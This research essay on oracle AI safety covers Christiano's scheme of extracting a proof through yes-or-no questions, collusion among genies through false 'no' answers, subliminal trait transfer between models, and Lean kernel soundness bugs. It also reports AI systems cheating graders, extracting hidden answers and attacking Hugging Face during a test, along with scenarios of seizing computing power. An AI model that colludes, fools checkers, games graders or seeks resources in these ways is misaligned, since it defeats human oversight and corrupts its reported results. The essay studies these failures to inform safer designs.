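The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a test held every two years since 1994, keeps prediction separate from measurement. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have not yet published. The organisers release the proteins' amino acid sequences, and teams submit their predictions before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

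This procedure prevents the teams from copying the laboratory's structure. But their predictions can still influence that structure unless the laboratory finishes it before seeing them or obtains its phases without them. Designers using CASP's method for an oracle would have to prevent both kinds of influence, especially once the oracle's predictions were good enough for laboratories to want them as starting models.

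### Ranking the four kinds

In the table, a rank of 1 marks the kind of target that an answer can disturb least. The ranks for the fact apply when people word the question with ordinary care, and those for the record apply when they use the usual checks. Constants of nature rank ahead of theorems for the fact because a theorem can refer to an oracle and a constant can't. Theorems rank ahead for the record because a machine can check a proof more reliably than a laboratory can measure a constant.

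| Kind of target | Isolation of the fact | Isolation of the record | Main weakness | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 2 | 1 | The statement may refer to the oracle, and the answer may affect whether anyone settles it | Exclude self-reference and grade formal proofs |
| Computation | 3 | 2 | The input may arrive after the answer, or the program may take too long to run again | Freeze all inputs and run the program on separate machines |
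| Physical constant | 1 | 3 | Laboratories may stop looking for errors when they reach the expected value | Blind the analysis and seal the oracle's answer |
| Protein structure | 4 | 4 | The question may allow several shapes, and the prediction may supply the phases | Specify the chain, conditions and state, and solve the structure without the prediction |

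## Whether the choice among true answers can be removed

Even if a fact and its record are both secure, an oracle that supplies a proof can still choose which proof to supply. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposes rebuilding the proof from many yes-or-no replies instead of asking for it, so that no machine supplies a proof of its own choosing.

### Rebuilding a proof one bit at a time

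People put each question to a new genie. The genie may send one candidate proof to a filter, which checks that the proof is valid and has the required length and opening symbols. The filter then discards the proof and shows only "yes" or "no", always at a fixed time. People release the genie after a "yes" and destroy it after a "no". A genie can lie only by withholding a proof it has found, which results in a "no" and therefore its destruction.

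Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the genies can find four proofs of a theorem: 0101, 0110, 1100 and 10010. The search would go as follows.

| Question | Can the genie find a proof that has... | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | length 1? | no |
| 2 | length 2? | no |
| 3 | length 3? | no |
| 4 | length 4? | yes |
| 5 | length 4 and begins with 0? | yes |
| 6 | length 4 and begins with 00? | no |
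| 7 | length 4 and begins with 010? | yes |
| 8 | length 4 and begins with 0100? | no |

Only 0101 remains, and people can run the checker on it themselves. It is a canonical answer, the one correct answer selected by a rule that people set in advance. Here the rule is to take the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first of the shortest if there is a tie. The search takes about two questions per bit, one to establish the length and one the content.

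The rule selects the shortest proof that the genies can find, which may not be the shortest that exists. One reader suggested making the genie prove that no shorter proof exists. People could in principle check this themselves by testing every shorter string, but another commenter put the practical limit at about 2⁷⁰ strings, which covers proofs of about 70 bits, or nine characters of text. Christiano wanted only the shortest proof the genie could find, and he admitted that this made it hard to define what it means for the genie to have no influence.

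A canonical answer can still be harmful. If almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity, to use Christiano's example, the shortest one probably would too. The procedure is meant only to stop the genie from picking an unusually bad answer.

It is also slow. A proof of a million bits needs about two million questions, which would take 38 years at ten minutes each. If there were a million possible lengths, people could find the right one in 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range, but they would still need a million questions for the bits.

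### Letting chance pick the proof

Christiano's faster version uses random constraints to eliminate all but one of the proofs. To make a constraint, people toss a coin for each position in the proof and mark the positions where it lands heads. They then toss once more to decide whether the bits in those positions must add up to an even or an odd number. Any given proof has a one-half chance of passing. If there are N proofs and people impose k constraints, the average number that pass them all is

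N / 2ᵏ

With N = 1,024 and k = 10, this average is exactly 1, but sometimes no proof survives and sometimes several do. The table gives the chances if each proof survives independently of the others.

| Constraints | Average survivors | No survivor | Exactly one | More than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 11 | 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
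| 12 | 0.25 | 78% | 19% | 3% |

Odd-or-even constraints don't quite satisfy this assumption. Whether one proof survives doesn't affect the chance that any other single proof does, but survival can be linked across three or more proofs. For example, if the 1,024 proofs are all possible settings of ten free bits, the chance that exactly one survives ten constraints is 29% instead of 37%.

A weaker guarantee holds for any set of proofs. The average number of survivors is N/2ᵏ, and the average number of ordered pairs of survivors is N(N − 1)/4ᵏ. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound on the chance that exactly one proof survives. For N = 1,024, the bound is close to zero with 10 constraints, 25% with 11 and 19% with 12. *Entanglement Theory and the Quantum Simulation of Many-Body Physics* (2008) gives a version of this result in which the chance is above one in eight with one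 or two more constraints than would leave one survivor on average, which means 11 or 12 here.

Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published the method in the mid-1980s for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether puzzles become easier when they are guaranteed to have at most one solution. They showed that random constraints can turn a puzzle with many solutions into a puzzle with one, so a fast method for puzzles with one solution would give a fast randomised method for puzzles with many.

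Their difficulty was that nobody knows N in advance. *BQP, meet NP* (2024) explains that if people know N roughly, they can isolate a single solution with a constant chance of success. Otherwise they have to guess k, and the chance falls to roughly 1/n for a puzzle with n unknown bits. *Quantum algorithm for Valiant-Vazirani reduction* (2026) describes the usual remedy of trying every value of k in turn.

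There are also limits to improving the guess. *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers for Explicit Affine Witness Isolation* (2026) describes a proof by Dell, Kabanets, van Melkebeek and Watanabe that a natural class of methods, which use the puzzle without examining how it works inside, cannot succeed more than about 1/n of the time. A method that does examine it could succeed more than two-thirds of the time only if small circuits could solve every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

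Christiano avoided guessing how many constraints to use by asking the genies. People draw up a long list of constraints and ask whether a genie can find a proof that passes the first k. They use binary search to find the largest k that gets a yes. If proofs survive the constraints independently of each other and the genies are honest, exactly one proof passes at that k about 72% of the time. People can test for a second survivor by asking a genie to send the filter two different surviving proofs, and draw new constraints if the genie succeeds.

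This is how he arrived at about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. A trillion is roughly 2⁴⁰, so finding the length takes 40 questions. If each symbol is a bit, there are at most 2 to the power of a trillion proofs of that length, so k lies between zero and about a trillion. Finding k takes another 40 questions. An alphabet of 128 symbols would add three more questions, because each symbol would then be seven bits. At ten minutes per question, 80 questions take a little over 13 hours.

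In one last step, the filter lets a whole proof through. This is safe only if exactly one proof satisfies all the constraints, leaving the genie no choice. People's coin tosses pick this proof at random, whereas the slower version yields the alphabetically first proof.

### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

Christiano later added a note saying the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referring readers to comments by Wei Dai and another user, cousin_it. The scheme's weak point is the filter's "no", because people can't tell whether the filter really failed or only pretended to.

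One false no can change the result. If the genie that receives question 5 in the table above withholds its proof, people conclude that no proof of length 4 begins with 0. The search then arrives at 1100, even if every later genie is honest.

A lie can gain even more in the faster version. Suppose there are 2⁵⁰⁰ valid proofs, as in the earlier example of a proof with 500 free choices. While looking for the right k, people ask about 512 constraints and get a true no. They then ask about 256, and the genie withholds its proof. The search settles on 255 constraints, which about 2²⁴⁵ proofs pass. If a second genie conceals that more than one proof passes, the genie that sends the final proof has 245 bits of choice.

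Christiano first argued that no genie would sacrifice itself for this, because each cares most about its own release. An objection in the comments was that the genies all reason in the same way and know it. Under timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling what every agent that reasons like it will do, so the genies could follow a common plan without communicating. One commenter suggested that they might settle on an obvious target, such as the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message, and answer no whenever the search strayed from it.

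Suppose each genie values its release at 1 and its destruction at 0, and puts an extra value v on a harmful proof reaching people. The plan sacrifices two of the 80 genies. A genie that doesn't yet know which question it will get expects 0.975 + v from the plan and 1 from honesty, so it prefers the plan if v is above 0.025. Once it learns that it is one of the two, it gets v by withholding its proof and 1 by being honest. At v = 0.1, every genie would agree to the plan in advance, and the plan works if the two sacrificed genies keep to it even though each would do better by being honest.

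A later reader asked Christiano whether he still trusted the scheme in light of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which describes such a case. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. A powerful being gives one of them control of the universe, depending on whether the millionth digit of π is odd or even. If it is odd, the paperclip agent gets a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it is even, the staple agent gets one that can produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The digit turns out to be odd, and the staple agent asks for control because both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. The genies' equivalent of the unknown digit is which proofs exist, and so which genies must lose. Christiano replied that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme didn't work.

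#### The defence from what each genie values

In the original discussion, Christiano defended the scheme by appealing to the genie's goals. If a genie values its own release above everything else, no value of v can outweigh even a small chance of destruction, so it rejects the plan in advance as well. A commenter made the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the genies have no such reason to cooperate, because a destroyed genie gains nothing it values more than release.

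Christiano gave examples of goals that would work. A machine's goal might concern only whether people press a reward button before a punishment button, or only events before a certain date. He thought such goals would be much easier to write down than human values. One reply was that a machine able to improve itself would also have to keep its goal through every change, which might be the hardest part of the problem.

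Even a machine that kept such a goal might not behave as intended. A commenter suggested that a genie might expect to undo its punishment after taking over the world. Christiano himself later worried that a machine might leave the reward button alone because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real button would be pressed only if the simulated machine left its button alone.

He compared his argument to one about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one, whatever the closed one contains, yet people who take only the closed box end up richer. He rejected the argument for taking both boxes, and his claim that a genie always does better by answering yes had the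 same form.

The defence makes the scheme depend on knowing the machine's goals, but Christiano designed it for a machine that nobody could trust. If people can't establish those goals, the machine can still choose which proof to give, and the yes-or-no questions only make some choices less favourable to its goals.

### Questions with only one answer

The commenter who described the common plan also proposed asking only questions with unique answers. If people can prove for themselves that a question has only one correct answer, the genies cannot steer towards a different true answer.

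For example, when divided by 17, the first four powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 9, 10 and 13. The first sixteen powers all leave different remainders, so only one exponent from 1 to 16, which is 4, gives a remainder of 13. With a prime hundreds of digits long, finding the exponent can be beyond any ordinary computer, although checking a proposed exponent takes a fraction of a second. A short theorem about prime numbers shows that the exponent is unique, so nobody has to rely on the machine for that.

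Questions with only one solution can still be hard, as Valiant and Vazirani's theorem shows. But the random constraints used in the theorem can't make every question safe, because people would need to know that only one solution had survived. Without an independent estimate of N, the original number of solutions, they would have to rely on the machine's answer that there was no other.

Even with a unique answer, the machine can still claim to have failed, so up to one bit of choice remains per question.

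### Rewriting a proof before anyone reads it

For theorems with many proofs, people could let the machine write any proof and then rewrite it themselves with a simple program. The program would rename the variables in order of appearance, delete every line that the conclusion doesn't depend on, sort the remaining lines by a fixed rule, and replace each group of interchangeable steps with one standard step. People would read only the rewritten proof, after checking it again.

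If the 500 free choices in the earlier proof are all between interchangeable steps, the rewriting program turns all 2⁵⁰⁰ versions into the same text, and the choice falls from 500 bits to zero. Unlike the yes-or-no search, this works regardless of what the machine values, but the rewriting program must be correct, just as the proof checker must be for the search.

The program can't remove a choice between different mathematical ideas. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying any finite list of primes together and adding one. Euler's argument uses the fact that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Renaming and reordering can't turn one argument into the other, so a machine with 16 such arguments to choose from would still have 4 bits of choice.

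In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove the intermediate lemmas from proofs in basic logic. This takes away the machine's choice of lemmas, but the rewritten proof can be too long for any computer to store, and it would lose much of what mathematicians hoped to learn. The most practical standard form therefore removes differences of style and keeps the main argument, which greatly reduces the machine's choice without eliminating it.

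### Traces in the output of present models

The machine discussed so far is hypothetical and chooses its words with a purpose. Experiments on language models have found something related but simpler. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on its traits through text that has no apparent connection with them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats, and ask the student for its favourite animal. In one of the paper's tests, which used a love of wolves instead,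 the share of the student's replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

That result depended on particular conditions. When Nief and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instruction at test time, the figure was only 12.9%. They had trained the model with LoRA, which adds small adjustable parts and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

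#### Correct answers that carry a trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect occurs with computer code and written-out reasoning as well as with lists of numbers.

Reasoning is the closest case to an oracle that proves theorems, because a checker can confirm the final answer while the model is free to choose the steps. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had teacher models with a favourite animal solve school mathematics problems. They discarded every solution that had a wrong final answer or mentioned the animal. Student models trained on the rest became more likely to name that animal, by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models, with a range of 0.3 to 13.3. The change was −0.2 points for students of teachers without a favourite.

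Filtering for correct answers didn't remove the trace. When Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the problems, many students still picked up the trait. A penalty early in training that kept the student close to its original behaviour worked better. It reduced the average increase to 0.9 points and preserved most of the improvement in mathematics.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal depends on the order of the numbers. They replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. The scrambled lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another such family.

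A standard form for proofs would be stricter than rewording or scrambling, because it would also fix how often each symbol appears. If every question has one correct answer in one permitted form, all teachers that answer correctly produce the same text, so no one can tell from the text which teacher wrote it.

#### Whether teacher and student must be related

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed between copies of the same base model (the model developers start from before further training) but not between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation. They find that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that training the student on the teacher's output shifts the student's activity in a similar direction. Different models represent the same idea with different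 directions, so a shift that helps one model predict the numbers may not help another.

By October 2026 the condition looked less strict. Tang and colleagues trained many students and counted how often one had a stronger preference than every control student, whose teachers had no favourite.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
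| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a base model is therefore unnecessary, though it makes the effect far stronger. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds that transfer between different models is substantially weaker. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models has succeeded when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it isn't only a product of LoRA. Most of their detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters,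 which are tiny by current standards.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that more than a taste for animals can pass this way. They trained a teacher to count letters accurately, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. After training only on the teacher's number lists, the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before. In both experiments, the teacher and student started as the same model.

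#### Traces and deliberate choices

None of these experiments shows a model choosing its words to influence a reader. The traces seem to come from accidental links inside the model, which a deliberate signal would not need. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which should create more accidental links, and the effect became stronger. Blank and colleagues gave teachers random internal shifts that stood for no trait, and the students learned those too.

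When the teacher receives its trait as an instruction, it is less clear whether it is trying to pass the trait on. Nief and colleagues quote one instruction to imbue answers with love for the animal, so the teacher might in some sense be trying. That doesn't explain the letter-counting result, where the teacher acquired its skill through training and had no instruction to pass it on. The effect is also hard to direct at a particular trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 traits and found that related traits tend to pass together, while the strength of any single trait varies considerably.

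Tests published in 2025 found that models had a limited ability to hide messages on purpose, though newer models may be better at it.

A hidden threat in a proof targets whoever reads it, while a subliminal trace has no effect on a mathematician and matters only if developers train another model on the proof. Developers might well do that, since checked proofs are good training material. An oracle with a harmful trait could then pass it to its successor without planning to, and copies that share a trait are the most likely to follow a common plan later.

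Using only questions with one correct answer would block most of this, with two exceptions. The first is that developers sometimes train a student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, as Dubiński and colleagues did in the chess experiment. Two teachers can write the same correct answer with different probabilities, so developers would have to train the student on the text alone. The second is the choice of which questions to answer. If a teacher fails on some problems and developers discard its failures, the remaining set depends on the teacher, even if each problem has only one correct answer.

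## Whether a fixed answer restrains the system that looks for it

If a question has one correct answer in one permitted form, an oracle has almost no choice about what people read. But it has to find that answer first, and it searches on real computers with whatever information and access it has. During the search it may still be able to change its score, even though it can't change a fixed truth.

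### What the system can still influence

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing can influence another. A similar diagram for an oracle would have arrows from the true answer and the system's submitted answer to the grader's verdict, and from the verdict to the score. When a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, there is also an arrow from its forecast to the true answer, because the forecast can change what happens and so raise the AI's score. That arrow is absent when the true answer is fixed.

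The diagram still has three routes from the system's actions to its score. The system might deceive the grader or tamper with it. It might acquire computing power or information that makes a correct answer more likely. It might also influence which questions people ask next, and so how well it scores on them.

Suppose designers award one point for each proof the grader accepts, and the grader accepts every valid proof. The expected score on one question is

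p + (1 − p)·e

where p is the chance that the submitted proof is valid and e is the chance that the grader accepts it if it is invalid. With p = 0.3 and a perfect grader, the question is worth 0.3 points to the system. If extra computing power raises p to 0.8, it is worth 0.8 points. If the grader accepts anything, it is worth a full point, however bad the proof. The theorem is the same in all three cases. The total score is the sum over all questions, so the system also gains if people ask more questions or easier ones.

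Scoring by squared error has the same problem, because it rewards the oracle for learning more as well as for honestly reporting what it currently believes. An oracle that honestly gives a conjecture a 70% chance of having a proof expects a squared error of 0.21. If more computation settled whether a proof exists, the error would fall to zero.

### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

One thought experiment takes the incentive to acquire computing power to its extreme. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to do so, wiping out humanity. A 2003 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits a similar idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. In his version, the program takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers.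 According to the wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the idea only "possibly originates" with Minsky.

The machine in this story causes the disaster before it has any proof to give, so asking for a canonical proof wouldn't help. It doesn't change whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the disaster doesn't depend on anyone reading its answer.

Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. First, the AI might fail to foresee the harm. He thought this unlikely in a machine clever enough to take the solar system apart, and he expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to appear in the laboratory first. As a simple safeguard, he suggested having the AI check an action's consequences more thoroughly if it affected a large mass of matter. Second, somebody might have made solving the hypothesis the machine's ultimate goal. People want a proof for some further reason and would not sacrifice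 six billion lives to get it, but the machine's goal leaves out that context. Yudkowsky thought only someone extraordinarily reckless could build such a machine.

Training by reward makes this mistake easier to make than he supposed. One obvious way to train a theorem prover is to give it one point per accepted proof, but that reward leaves out every reason people wanted the proof. A trained system doesn't necessarily adopt its reward as a goal, but if it did, that goal would give it no reason not to seize other people's computers.

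Extra computing power can help a system answer questions about long programs. A machine that performs 10¹² steps a second needs about three years to run a program of 10²⁰ steps. A thousand such machines need a little over a day if the work can be divided among them. A system that had one machine, a week to answer and no shortcut could answer in time only by obtaining more machines.

Measurements are also valuable for questions about physical constants and proteins. A system scored on predicting the shape of an enzyme would gain from reading a laboratory's unpublished data, and one scored on estimating the gravitational constant would gain if physicists ran more experiments.

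An oracle with no network connection has few ways to act on these incentives, but it could still influence people through its answers. For example, it might exaggerate how close it is to a proof so that people give it another month of computing time.

### Success on an idealised computer

Around 2016, the writer who proposed the self-improving mathematical oracle mentioned earlier suggested a way to take the physical machine out of the objective. The writer defined success on an idealised computer, a mathematical object that runs a program step by step and has no hardware or network connection. A question asks for an object with certain properties and a proof that it has them. A program M answers a question q in time T if, on the idealised computer, it has shut down within T steps and produced an answer that a proof verifier accepts. Its strength is

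strength(M) = P(M answers q in time T)

where people choose the probability distribution of q in advance.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions, and a program answers 400 of them within a billion steps each, so its strength is 0.4. Taking over a data centre wouldn't raise this figure, because the idealised computer still allows only a billion steps per question. Tampering with the verifier on a real computer wouldn't raise it either, because the verifier in the definition is a mathematical function. Persuading people to ask easier questions also wouldn't help, because the distribution doesn't change. A program's strength is therefore itself a fixed target.

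This lets people ask one oracle for a better one. They ask the program of strength 0.4 for a new program, with a proof that it is stronger and that it shuts down when it finishes. If the verifier accepts the proof, they run the new program and ask it for a successor. Each oracle switches off after its step, so people control the pace of improvement. The writer claimed that an oracle built this way would not try to take over resources or trick its operators, because the search favours programs that do well in an imaginary world.

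The writer also warned that this was no guarantee. The same general principles that make a program good at solving problems might also lead it to search for weaknesses in a computer system. A successor that probes its surroundings might then be easier to produce than one that doesn't. As a partial remedy, the writer suggested that the measure of strength favour proofs found earlier, so that a program would gain nothing by using the time left before the deadline.

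Strength alone isn't enough. Suppose two programs answer the same 450 questions, but one also contains instructions for what to do if it finds a network connection. Those instructions never run on the idealised computer, so both programs have a strength of 0.45, and the oracle could propose either with a valid proof. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* offers some protection, because it allows a change to a program only if the new version isn't significantly more complex. That rule would tend to exclude added instructions, but it wouldn't tend to exclude a general problem-solving method that also worked on networks.

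*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out a similar gap in proofs that a program is safe. Such a proof concerns a mathematical model of how the program runs, and a real machine may differ from the model.

To make a fixed answer a stronger restraint, people could store a program and all its inputs before a search, then repeat the search on an isolated computer. If they awarded the point only when the same answer appeared within T steps, taking computing power from elsewhere would earn the system nothing. One reader of the 2016 proposal expected weaker AI provers to help as well, because people could use them to build provably secure software before a powerful oracle existed, so that the oracle would need a hardware fault to break out.

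### Goals that end and goals that don't

A system's incentive to influence later questions depends on whether its goal ever ends. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes "once-off" goals, which no later event can undo once the machine has achieved them. Proving a theorem is one example. A machine with no other goal would have no reason to keep itself running after it found the proof, or to care what people asked next. Yudkowsky thought it might then fall idle, act at random, or carry on with some leftover part of its plan. Until it found the proof, though, it would have as much use for extra computers as any other machine.

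A goal of proving as many theorems as possible never ends. A machine with this goal gains from staying switched on and from steering people towards easy questions. Suppose it has a 5% chance of proving an open conjecture and a 95% chance of proving each of 20 routine lemmas. It would prove 0.05 theorems on average if people spend the next month on the conjecture, and 19 if they spend it on the lemmas. It could push them towards the lemmas by pretending to fail at harder problems.

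Armstrong's rule of rewarding each answer separately removes this incentive if training produces a system that optimizes only for the current answer. Bengio and colleagues would not reward any consequences.

### How far people can trust a proof checker

Repeating a search and limiting the oracle to one question don't remove the need for a grader. In an entry to Armstrong's contest, Giammona proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for a formal proof of an important theorem. The oracle's loss would be 0 if theorem-proving software accepted the proof and 1 if it didn't. Giammona thought Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, was the most promising choice, but also suggested picking at random from several such programs.

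Choosing the proof-checking program at random reduces the reward for a false proof but doesn't remove it. If the oracle knows of a flaw in one of four programs, exploiting it gives an expected loss of 0.75, compared with a loss of 1 for having no proof. If all four programs have to accept the proof, the oracle gains nothing from a false one unless it can fool them all.

#### A small core and its errors

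Lean's designers limit how much code people have to trust. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that Lean's core proof checker, the kernel, accepts only programs in a very simple language. Other parts of Lean help people write proofs, which the kernel then checks. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, few enough for people to audit, and the rest of Lean and its mathematical library at millions.

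Even a flawless kernel depends on its axioms. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains that consistent axioms are enough for a statement such as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no counterexample exists. If the axioms proved the conjecture and it were false, some even number above 2 would not be the sum of two primes. A finite calculation from the same axioms would prove that too, so the axioms would be inconsistent. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, so an error in the code is a more pressing worry.

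A soundness bug is a kernel error that lets someone prove a false statement. Even one is serious, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In late 2025, *The Equational Theories Project* described such bugs as rare but not unheard of. In the summer of 2026, people found several, often with help from AI.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance and which exploited another kernel bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short example on 28 July, and that the developers had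 a fix within an hour of his report. A later version, Lean 4.34.0, fixed three more soundness issues that OpenAI had reported after using AI to look for them.

Checking a proof twice makes such errors harder to exploit. Lean's developers recommend a separate tool, comparator, for proofs that may be dishonest. Hulin's bug didn't affect it, but Kumar's did. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that nanoda, an external checker, didn't share Kumar's bug. But nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both bugs. Independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against a system that searches for flaws in all of them.

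Errors outside the kernel can also make a false proof appear to pass. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a text-handling error. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older bug that let one of Lean's commands report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary checks. The paper recommends the strictest possible checking wherever an AI's training reward depends on Lean.

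*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that there is no end to what people have to trust, since the kernel relies on the compiler that built it and the operating system beneath it. That is true, but an honest mathematician is unlikely to write an invalid proof that happens to exploit an error in any of them. Training is more likely to produce such a proof, because it rewards whatever the checker accepts. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million. If a system submits ten million invalid proofs during training, about ten will earn a reward, and training will make similar proofs more common. This can happen without the system planning it or knowing how the checker works. People can recheck the proofs later with a corrected kernel, but the rewards will already have shaped the system.

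#### When a proof needs a long calculation

In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) were concerned about computer algebra systems, programs that solve equations and work out integrals. They regarded these programs as primitive mathematical oracles and found that their design makes them less reliable than theorem provers. A computer algebra system is a large collection of methods that don't always fit together, though it looks like a single program.

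For instance, such a system may simplify (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 to x − 1 = 0 and give the solution x = 1, although the original expression is 0/0 at that point. It may also give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which fails when n = −1, where the answer is ln x. Sarma and Hay accepted that these errors rarely matter in practice, but worried that they could spread through later calculations or that a more general AI could exploit them to manipulate people.

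They described several ways to combine theorem provers with computer algebra systems. The safest is to have the theorem prover prove every simplification, but then somebody would have to redo the hundreds of years of human work that went into computer algebra systems. As an easier measure, they suggested marking each step that relied on computer algebra and giving it a rough level of confidence. People would trust a result more if two independently developed systems agreed on it.

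More recent projects let an untrusted program do the calculation and supply a certificate, extra information that makes the result easy to check. If a program outputs 12,673 = 19 × 23 × 29, a theorem prover can check it by multiplying the factors. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) uses certificates in this way, so that data from outside Lean are "only checked, never trusted".

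Checking a certificate can itself take a long calculation, so that project runs 25 of its checks outside the kernel. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool that proves how many solutions a logical formula has, also relies on Lean's compiler and the software that runs the compiled code. People then have to trust far more than the kernel's 5,000 lines, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* notes that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. *count-catcher*'s developers tested their checker on more than twelve million generated and altered certificates, and it accepted only those with a correct count. This is good evidence that accidental errors are rare, but it doesn't show how the checker would fare against a system trained to get certificates accepted.

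### What present models do to their graders

AI systems already try to get around their graders. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to score better. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

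The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but they show how much a score can depend on the grader. A hidden answer is fixed, since the model's output can't change it, but the model still looked for it by forbidden means.

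In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Both cases involved general models that had software tools and a lot of information about computers. A system trained only on formal proofs, without such tools, might have no information that other computers or people exist, so it would be much less able to seek computing power or influence later questions. METR also warns that the instructions given to a model can affect how often it cheats, so its results can't predict how often a theorem prover would cheat.

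A system trained only on proofs submits every proof to a checker, so it could learn to exploit a flaw in the checker without knowing anything about the outside world. Restricting its training to proofs therefore protects more against a search for extra computers than against false proofs. People lose even that protection if they put their mathematical questions to a general model instead, because the model already knows about computers, networks and the people who grade it.

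## What questions with fixed answers have delivered for science, safety and power

General models, not provers trained only on formal proofs, have answered the hardest mathematical questions so far. Their results from the second half of 2026 show how much people can gain from questions with fixed answers, but they don't show whether a safely confined oracle could have done the same work.

### Conjectures waiting for a proof

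In the provability oracle dialogue, Bob's field seldom had an exact theorem that needed a proof, but other parts of mathematics have hundreds. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left many precisely worded questions, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 into a test for AI models. Bloom chose problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

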